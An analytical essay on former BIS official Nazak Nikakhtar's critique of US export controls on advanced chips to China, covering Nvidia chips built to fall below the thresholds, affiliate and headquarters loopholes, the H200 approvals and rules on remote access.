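# Nazak Nikakhtar's critique of the October 2022 and October 2023 chip export controls

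## The two rules and Nikakhtar's objection to them

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued the restrictions and revised them on October 17, 2023. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who ran BIS on an acting basis in 2019, wanted them to go much further. She argues that the controls covered too little and came too late, and that Chinese firms could often get around them legally.

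Nikakhtar started at BIS as an industry analyst in 2002 and then worked on trade cases elsewhere in Commerce until 2007. She returned as Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis from 2018 to 2021, according to *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar*, her biography at the law firm Wiley Rein. In February 2019 she also took on the top job at BIS. President Trump nominated her in April to hold it permanently, but she stepped down and returned to her other post, ExecutiveGov reported. At Wiley she advises companies on export licenses and has represented US industries in antidumping cases, which seek duties on unfairly cheap imports. She is also a strategic advisor to the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank that in October 2023 published an argument about older chips similar to hers. She testifies in her own name, and in a footnote to her 2023 testimony she disclaimed any link to the views of Wiley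 or its clients.

### How a US export control works

Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official who often disagrees with Nikakhtar, writes in *Export Controls and the Meaning of National Security* (2023) that export controls govern the movement of goods, technology, software and services to "destinations, end uses, and end users." An exporter has to check all of these.

An exporter first checks the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items by their technical specifications. Anything under BIS's authority that isn't on the list is classed as EAR99 and usually ships without a license. For a listed item, the exporter checks whether exports to the destination country need a license and whether an exception applies. The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license because of security or foreign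 policy concerns. Even an EAR99 item may need a license if the buyer is on this list. Whether a listing also covers a company's affiliates (firms tied to it by ownership, shared management or close business dealings) is a separate question that is important to Nikakhtar's case.

A license requirement obliges exporters to ask for approval but does not itself ban exports. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application, and their review policy can make the same entry on the control list a near-ban or a formality. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to grant the license. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without that presumption.

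An approved license carries conditions, and the buyer may not divert the item, meaning pass it to an unauthorized company, country or use. BIS can send officers to check, but Nikakhtar (2023) says in *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* that in China these visits last only a few hours and the Chinese government regulates them closely.

The foreign direct product rule extends US license requirements to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, so without this rule, a control on exports from the United States would miss much of the trade.

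### What the two rules did

On October 14, a week after the 2022 rule appeared, Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues (2022) explained it to Wiley's clients in *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The alert describes the rule without criticizing it.

BIS created new control list entries for high-performance chips and the computers that contain them. It measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Exporting chips above the limits to China requires a license, and applications are reviewed under a presumption of denial. BIS said it worried that these chips would speed up Chinese military planning, improve weapons design and testing, and assist human rights abuses.

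The supercomputer controls are based on end use, so an exporter needs a license if it knows that certain chips or computing goods will go into a supercomputer in China.

BIS controlled chipmaking tools in both ways. It listed some advanced machines by type, including equipment for depositing thin layers of material on a wafer. It also required a license for any item under its authority, including EAR99 goods, that the exporter knows will help a plant in China make chips beyond set technical thresholds. For logic chips, which do the computing, the threshold is a node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. BIS reviewed license applications case by case for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

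The last part now requires US persons to get a license to ship, arrange shipments of, or service items for the plants in question, even if the items are wholly foreign. Nikakhtar and colleagues noted that this can apply to a US company that helps a foreign affiliate sell foreign-made products to China, although US controls would not ordinarily cover such a sale.

BIS also added broader foreign direct product rules for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. To ease the transition, it issued a temporary license, valid until April 7, 2023, that let companies from outside China and other restricted countries keep assembling and testing controlled products there for customers elsewhere. Although the dispute is over the rule's narrowness, many people at the time still thought it very broad. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International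 Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the package "the most expansive export control action in decades."

The 2023 revision came as three rules. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes them as an attempt to close loopholes, with no major departure from the original aim. In the first rule, which covered chips, BIS added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS did this because buyers could combine a larger number of smaller chips to match the power of the restricted ones. BIS also applied the chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and extended the license requirements to more than 40 jurisdictions, according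 to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. The second rule expanded the list of controlled tools and the set of countries covered. The third added Chinese firms to the Entity List. Most of this took effect on November 17, 2023.

### Small yard, high fence

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used a slogan to explain why the government drew the limits where it did. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said the administration was protecting "our foundational technologies with a small yard and high fence." The yard is the set of restricted technologies, and the fence is how hard they are to get.

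Seven months earlier, Sullivan had sounded more sweeping. In a September 2022 speech that the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* quotes, he dropped the old "sliding scale," under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough, and said that the country "must maintain as large a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The two statements are compatible because the goal of a maximal lead applies only to the small set of technologies inside the yard.

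BIS stressed that it meant to stop only the most advanced and sensitive chips and tools, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips* (2023). The chip industry had urged the bureau to keep its restrictions targeted and to adopt them together with allies. Otherwise, it warned, foreign companies might drop US-origin parts rather than pay to comply, and controls on US technology lose their effect once foreign products contain none. BIS followed the advice on targeting more closely than the advice on allies. Thea Kendler, who ran its export administration, conceded that the controls "are not multilateral" but said the bureau "could not wait," as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023) reported.

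### The charge against "nuanced" rules

Nikakhtar criticized the 2022 rule seven months after the client alert, in testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on May 11, 2023. She attached her Senate testimony from May 2022, which predates the rule. She told the House subcommittee that US policy was "nuanced," which she meant as a criticism. Companies that depend on Chinese sales lobby for light regulation, she said, and the government responds with thin rules that give "the appearance of protecting national security" and leave carve-outs for business.

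Nikakhtar thinks such rules reflect a bad bargain, in which the United States sells technology to China, invests the proceeds in the next generation and so "runs faster." She replies that Chinese subsidies far exceed what any US company earns from its sales to China, so China ends up with both the technology and the larger budget. She also argues that because the Chinese government and the Communist Party can coordinate Chinese companies, a rule that precisely separates permitted from forbidden trade shows those companies how to get around it, for example by having one company buy on behalf of another that the rule names.

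Nikakhtar claims both that the rules have gaps and that officials left those gaps open to protect sales. Readers can check the first claim against the text of the rules, but the second is about motive, and she cites no document from the drafting of the 2022 rule to support it. Elsewhere in the same testimony, she suggests a milder explanation, that the government may have "underestimated" how hard Chinese authorities and US companies would work to exploit the gaps. Her case for broader rules holds under either explanation. She also points out that only about 0.7 percent of US exports to China require a license, but this is weak support because the total includes farm goods and many other products that don't belong on a control list.

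Section L of the testimony turns to the October 2022 rule itself and lists four gaps:

- Chinese firms operating in China can re-incorporate outside the country and so sidestep the license requirements.
- Foreign-made items that derive from controlled US technology can reach companies on the Entity List by diversion through Chinese companies that are not on it.
- The tool controls apply only to production at leading-edge nodes, such as 14/16 nanometers and below for logic chips, although most of the equipment can make older and newer chips alike with minor adjustments.
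- US persons may still work in Chinese plants on older chips, and the know-how they bring can also improve China's leading-edge production.

The list does not mention chips designed to fall just under the performance limits. Yet according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS later said that the original controls had left China with access to chips nearly as good as the best for training AI models.

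Separately, Nikakhtar testified that the 2022 rule did "virtually nothing" about China's huge expansion of capacity to make legacy chips. The term usually means chips at nodes of 28 nanometers and above, but Nikakhtar counts from 22 and calls them "advanced/legacy." Her concern is commercial first and military second. She fears that a flood of cheap Chinese chips would ruin the producers whose sales pay for research on the newest ones.

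Her general remedy is for BIS to review every application to send sensitive technology to China under a presumption of denial, a step she calls "very drastic," and to grant no such licenses until China permits full end-use checks. Industry objects that strict controls will drive US firms abroad, and she replies that no other country offers a comparable place to do business. She also rejects the claim that the chip industry needs Chinese revenue, arguing that it can find sales elsewhere and that dependence on an adversary is itself a risk. Neither reply addresses foreign customers who stop buying American products. She comes closest when she remarks that foreign suppliers may be unwilling to sell to China or may offer only inferior goods. That may well be true of some tools and not others, so it has to be argued product by product.

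Much of the argument at the hearing was about BIS's approval rate, which members and witnesses repeatedly put at 98 percent. "It's ridiculous," Nikakhtar said several times, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. Her written testimony shows that in 2021 BIS approved 86 percent of applications worldwide, denied 1.7 percent and returned the rest without a decision. Excluding the returned applications, the approval rate was 98 percent. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Steve Coonen, put the 2022 rate for China alone at 91 percent. Wolf's explanation was that exporters seldom file applications they expect to be denied. If he is right, a low denial rate is weak evidence that officials are lenient. Data on which items went to which kinds of buyer could settle the dispute, and Nikakhtar asked Congress to make BIS publish them.

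Nikakhtar blamed the attitude of BIS's licensing officials. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023) reports that she said enforcement officials take a hard line, while licensing officials are "pro-business" and need "a complete culture shift." She also told the subcommittee that 81 percent of the Chinese companies on the Entity List got case-by-case review, which in her view "essentially removes them" from the list. Wolf wanted to at least double the bureau's budget.

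One of her spoken remarks is hard to reconcile with her other statements. "Let me be clear, China no longer needs us," she said in her opening statement, which the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans* quotes at length. She said China already had the US technology it needed to make both legacy and leading-edge chips. Taken literally, that would leave little for tighter chip controls to accomplish. A year earlier, she had told the Senate that such independence was still a few years away. In November 2023, she again said imports made Chinese progress possible, in that case Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. This later account supports her policy, unlike the claim in her opening statement.

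Speaking in Washington the week of the October 2023 revision, Nikakhtar called US export controls "replete with loopholes" and the new rule "small bites taken out of the apple," according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Are Tech Export Restrictions Working on China?*. At a Wilson Center event in November, she gave the administration "credit" for its work on advanced chips but said that a country that starts late cannot proceed in a "small, strategic, nuanced manner," "because you have a whole ecosystem that you've ..." Export Compliance Daily reported. Sullivan's small-yard approach assumes that the technologies outside the yard can safely be left alone, but Nikakhtar argues that the United States has already lost ground in them and has to win it back.

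In August 2024 Nikakhtar was more polite but just as critical. She told the news outlet GZERO (2024) that "I commend the Biden administration" for trying to control sensitive technology, but that the rules "fall short" and still enable circumvention by Chinese entities and by others in third countries. She argued that the rules must also cover less advanced technology, because China has engineers who can make cutting-edge products with technology that nobody has thought to restrict. Because Chinese law requires companies to disregard US security rules, she said, officials should assume that anything they license to China will reach the Chinese state, and ask whether they can tolerate that. She wanted the rules relaxed for allies so that sales to them could replace sales to China.

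No statement by Nikakhtar from 2025 or 2026 on the chip rules has been found, and US policy has since loosened in some respects and tightened in others. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a licensing change in January 2026 reopened a path for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* introduced license requirements for chips bound for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

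## Chips designed to fall below the limits: the A800, H800 and H20

In May 2022, five months before the first rule appeared, Nikakhtar warned the Senate about overly narrow technical definitions. She was discussing "emerging technologies," which a 2018 law had required BIS to identify and control. She said the government could either wait until a technology matured and then define it precisely, as most entries on the control list do, or act sooner and control a broad category.

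She saw drawbacks in both precise and broad definitions. Precise definitions take longer to write, and officials who don't yet fully understand a technology may leave out something important. Developers can also make minor changes to a product to "design out" of the control. Broad definitions can be written sooner but cover more trade than security requires. To address this, she recommended requiring licenses only for the most dangerous countries and organizations and exempting allies, which would also mean less work for officials and exporters. She recommended this for either approach and did not choose between them in that passage, though she clearly favors broad definitions in her later testimony.

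Nikakhtar has made no known public comment on the A800, H800, H20 or H200, which are AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Her list of gaps in the 2022 rule left out the A800, although the chip had been on sale for about six months. Applying her argument to these chips is therefore an inference, but they are close to what she described.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule required a license for a chip only if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

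Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at 600 GB/s. For the A800, Nvidia kept the score and cut the link to 400 GB/s.

The newer H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800, and has a 900 GB/s link. For the H800, Nvidia again kept the same score but slowed the link. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts the H800's link at 300 GB/s, while other published specifications list 400. At either speed, Nvidia could sell China a chip with more than three times the threshold computing power without a license, unless it knew that the chip was going into a supercomputer or to a restricted buyer.

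Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it," and that production had started in the third quarter of 2022, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*. The rule came out around the same time. Nvidia had a head start because the government had already restricted its best chips that August, which put $400 million in expected quarterly sales at risk, as Fortune (2023) reported.

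CSIS thinks BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It adds that a manufacturer could sell chips with "configurable" links and let the buyer raise the speed later. Nikakhtar argued in her 2023 testimony that any item able to perform at a controlled level should need a license, whatever its designers intended. That rule would cover configurable chips, but it would not have covered the A800 if, as Nvidia said, nobody could raise its speed.

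### The H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses because of their scores alone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a control threshold to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day," according to CSIS. But the A800 had been on sale for almost a year before the October 2023 change. The H800 had been available for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published *The H20 Problem* in April 2025.

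CSIS summarizes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower number applies only in combination with performance density. Under the 2023 rules, a data-center chip needs a license for China if it has any of the following:

- a score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the second limit. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is also below the third limit. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s.

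| Chip | Score | Link (GB/s) | Density | License needed under 2022 limits | License needed under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300–400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's score, so it is slow at training models. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, because the chip produces its output piece by piece and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), 19 percent more than the H100's 3.35. IFP reports that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, nearly the same as its advantage in memory speed.

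None of the 2023 limits applied to memory speed. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, but only when the memory was sold separately, so Chinese companies could still buy it as part of an H20.

BIS wrote its limits when inference was a small part of building the best models. By 2025, IFP points out, developers were using inference to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. So the H20 also bears out Nikakhtar's other warning, that a precise definition of a changing technology will leave out something that turns out to matter.

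### How much the gap mattered

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in early 2025 with its V3 and R1 models. According to IFP, DeepSeek built them mostly with H800s and H20s that it could buy legally. This is good evidence that the gap in the controls helped a leading Chinese developer, although DeepSeek might have managed with older or smuggled chips instead. DeepSeek's chief executive said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and never money, so even controls with this gap were slowing it down.

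H20 sales went far beyond that one case. IFP estimated that China had about a million H20s by April 2025, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion.

IFP also argued that those orders probably broke the existing rule on supercomputers, which covers even chips below the performance limits. To comply, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over roughly 500 data centers, with fewer than 2,700 in each. If IFP is right, BIS already had a broad control that could reach the H20 and had not used it. The problem would then be partly enforcement, and widening the definition of restricted chips would not have been the only solution. But enforcing a rule on end use requires knowing what the buyer does with the chips, which Nikakhtar thinks US officials can't find out in China.

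### Restriction, reversal and the H200

In April 2025, after the H20 had been on sale for more than a year, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China, citing the supercomputer rule. The restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge.

The restriction on the H20 lasted three months. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the government had promised to grant licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to negotiations over Chinese rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. Twenty former officials and policy experts protested in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). They argued that the Chinese military would end up using the chips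 and that every H20 took scarce manufacturing capacity away from American buyers. Nikakhtar did not sign the letter.

President Trump then offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

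On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200. This time the government relaxed its controls to allow a chip that Nvidia had not designed to fall below them. The H200 has the same score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, and faster memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China.

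The rule followed on January 13, 2026. BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. To qualify, a chip must have a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has 6 TB/s, so officials appear to have set the limits to fit products already on the market. IFP had proposed using memory bandwidth to tighten the controls, but in this rule it helps decide which chips get the easier review.

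The rule caps sales of each chip to China at half of its US sales. This would allow in almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in the year. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States and certify that US customers will not face shortages, and that the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. CNAS considers these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Nikakhtar's demand for full end-use checks first implies that she would judge them even more harshly.

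The approvals came close to the number CNAS had calculated. Commerce approved 879,000 chips from December 2025 through May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

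Far fewer chips reached China. In July 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" had been shipped. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. But Beijing was holding back approval for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

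### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's case is partly financial, since China brought in about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to The Express Tribune. IFP replies that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so capacity it doesn't use for China will go to other buyers. That is persuasive for chips Nvidia has yet to make, but less so for finished H20s, as the $5.5 billion charge shows. But if a broad rule had been in place from the start, Nvidia would have had little reason to make the H20 and would have avoided that loss. Nikakhtar has not made this point, but it follows from her preference for broad controls.

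The other part of the argument is that if Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers there will buy from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and write their software for Huawei's chips. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick put it more bluntly in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s H20 AI Chip Ban Was Reportedly Lifted* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also gave Huawei's progress as a reason for allowing H20 sales.

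How far Huawei could fill the gap depends on how many chips it can make. *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (House Select Committee on China, July 2025) said that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing.

A bigger problem for Nvidia's argument is that Beijing has limited imports of both the H20 and the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies clearly want the chips. American willingness to sell has not been enough to keep the Chinese market for Nvidia, and Beijing can support Huawei whatever Washington decides.

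### Whether a broader limit would have worked

A chipmaker can respond to any numerical limit by designing a chip just below it. If BIS had required a license at a score of 1,600 in 2022, Nvidia could have offered a chip scoring 1,599. After the April 2025 restriction, it was reportedly preparing a further downgraded H20. A lower limit does not prevent this, but it makes the chips that can be sold without a license less useful. A score of 1,599 is about a third of the A800's and a tenth of the H800's.

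Officials can also avoid relying on a score. IFP suggested restricting any data-center chip that comes packaged with restricted memory. That would have covered the H20 and is probably the closest proposal to the broad category Nikakhtar described in 2022. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted to set the limit at what Chinese firms can make themselves. His committee says this would also have covered the H20. However, the limit would loosen as Huawei improved.

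This history gives less support to Nikakhtar's claim that narrow rules are slow. BIS can tell a company by letter that a particular product needs a license, without writing a new rule, and it did so with Nvidia in August 2022 and again in April 2025. It could have stopped the A800 this way within weeks. The delays seem to have come at least as much from reluctance to act as from the time needed to draft precise definitions. A reluctant government could just as easily approve licenses under a broad rule. The H200 needed a license throughout, but that did not keep it out of China once the administration wanted it sold there.

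## Chinese subsidiaries, unlisted affiliates and third countries

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China because the chip fell below the limits. A chip above the limits could reach a Chinese company without a license if the rules did not cover the buyer. Two of the four gaps Nikakhtar listed in May 2023 concern buyers.

The 2022 rule required a license to send an advanced chip to China, but that requirement did not cover shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Nikakhtar said that Chinese firms could "re-incorporate outside of the PRC" to avoid the requirement. A company that already had a foreign subsidiary would not have needed to re-incorporate.

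The other is affiliates. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS had long applied an Entity List listing to a company's branch offices but not to its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. A subsidiary could buy what its parent could not, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary by name. An exporter still broke the rules if it knew that the parent would get the goods, but such knowledge is hard to prove.

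CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* discusses two Chinese companies on the Entity List whose cases came to light soon after the 2022 rule. SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, faced accusations of buying banned components through intermediaries. iFlytek, a voice recognition company, could rent A100s from cloud providers without a license. CSIS thought such loopholes were normal for a new regulation, since governments correct them as they are discovered.

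### Huawei and Honor

Nikakhtar's main example is Honor, a phone brand that belonged to Huawei when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei sold Honor in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen government, and said it kept no shares. But Nikakhtar called Honor a Huawei affiliate and "one of the principal entities" helping Huawei get around the listing. She found it "astounding" that BIS had not listed Honor after four years, although Honor was still part of Huawei for the first year and a half of that period.

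Her evidence is thin. She referred to "substantial information" about Honor's activities but cited only a 2021 Wired article, whose headline was that Honor "may not be as free from Huawei as it claims." Doubts about Honor's independence are reasonable, but they don't establish that it bought American goods for Huawei, and she identified no such purchase in her testimony.

BIS also didn't need a new rule to list Honor. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company poses a significant risk. Nikakhtar stressed how low this threshold is. If the evidence against Honor was as strong as she said, officials could have listed it but chose not to.

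### The 25 percent and 5 percent test

Her broader remedy was to stop treating affiliates one at a time. She took the method from antidumping cases, in which Commerce has to decide whether a foreign company is really independent. It would work as follows:

1. BIS would look at ownership. A stake of 25 percent or more would count as control, and 5 percent or more as affiliation. BIS would list as many of these companies by name as it could.
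2. For other ties, a test of facts would apply. Shared directors or managers, family connections and close relationships between supplier and customer could all make a company an affiliate. BIS would issue a regulation that put such companies on the list automatically, without naming them.
3. Exporters would investigate their own customers, as they already do to comply with Treasury sanctions.
4. An exporter that was still unsure could get a written certification from the buyer or give up the sale.

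The test would apply only to companies under the jurisdiction or control of China and other countries of concern. Nikakhtar describes the 25 percent figure in trade law as a threshold for government ownership, but she doesn't explain why it also suits ownership by a listed company.

Suppose a listed chipmaker owns 30 percent of a company that buys American equipment, and unlisted investors own the rest. Under Nikakhtar's test, the chipmaker controls the buyer, so exporters would need a license to sell the buyer anything under BIS's authority, including ordinary EAR99 goods. They would not need that license under a rule with a 50 percent threshold. The table compares the two approaches with the older standard, for buyers that BIS has not listed by name.

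| Buyer | Covered under older standard | Covered under 50 percent rule | Covered under Nikakhtar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch office of a listed company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listed company owns 60 percent | No | Yes | Yes (control) |
| Listed company owns 30 percent | No | No | Yes (control) |
| Two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent | No | Yes | Yes (control) |
| Listed company owns 10 percent | No | No | Yes (affiliation) |
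| No listed owner, but shared managers | No | No | Depends on the facts |

If Huawei's account of the sale is true, Honor belongs in the last row. Even a 5 percent threshold would not cover it, so the case for listing it would depend entirely on the test of facts.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS adopted part of this approach. In *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*, Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues (2025) told Wiley's clients that the Entity List would automatically cover any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS modeled the threshold on Treasury's sanctions rule.

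BIS adds together the stakes of several listed owners and applies the strictest license requirement that any of them faces, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*. An exporter that can't determine who owns a buyer has to resolve the doubt or get a license. As Nikakhtar had proposed, the rule covers companies without naming them and requires exporters to check. But its threshold is much higher than the one she proposed, and it has no test of facts.

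The company with a 30 percent listed owner would still have faced extra scrutiny from exporters. They would need to look more closely at buyers in which a listed company holds a minority stake, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls BIS Adopts OFAC Style 50 Percent Affiliates Rule*, but would not automatically need a license.

The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. Just before the year ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Legally distinct subsidiaries are therefore again outside a parent's listing unless BIS names them. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce with China.

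This is better evidence for Nikakhtar's complaint about affiliates than the Honor case, because BIS itself concluded that the older standard allowed diversion, wrote a rule to fix it and then shelved the rule. It also casts doubt on her remedy, since a government that gave up a 50 percent threshold would find a 25 percent one even harder to keep during trade negotiations.

### The headquarters test and the dispute over whether it lapsed

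BIS dealt with incorporation outside China sooner, at least for chips. From November 17, 2023, six months after Nikakhtar's testimony, exporters needed a license for advanced chips and computers containing them if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer was. A company run from Beijing could no longer avoid the requirement by incorporating in Singapore. The 2023 rules also extended the license requirement to other countries, but not to Singapore or Malaysia, where many data centers serve Chinese companies.

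In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS moved the headquarters test for those chips into the same section of its regulations as that requirement. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not make clear whether the headquarters test still applied.

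The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated May 31, 2026, said that the requirement still applied. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that its decision not to enforce that rule covered only the rule's new requirements.

Reuters described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that Commerce had created. One chip industry source estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips through it. McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced line at the time of the 2025 announcement, "very likely at scale." Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that trade lawyers saw the guidance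 as more of a clarification than a new restriction, although China's commerce ministry attacked it as an abuse of export controls. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* blamed uneven enforcement of a requirement that had existed since 2023.

BIS has the stronger reading of the text, because the headquarters test was not new in 2025. But BIS says it issued the guidance after exporters asked whether the test still applied, so some exporters were unsure. It also told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using their chips for the time being. Nobody has published a reliable count of what Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime, and the estimate of hundreds of thousands comes from a single unnamed source.

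The episode only partly supports Nikakhtar's preference for broad rules. The Diffusion Rule was broader than anything she had proposed, and the confusion began when the government abandoned it. But the rule also covered allies, which she wanted to exempt, and their protests were part of the reason it was abandoned.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without buying it by renting computing power through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing this service was outside its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the Wiley alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nikakhtar doesn't mention renting in her list of gaps in the 2022 rule, although iFlytek's case became an early example of it.

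In November 2026, the government imposed a license requirement on exporters who know that their advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could rent roughly 760 of them before the requirement applied.

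Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers linked data centers as a group, so an operator can't stay below it by spreading one customer's work among them. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips. Data centers already serving them have 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

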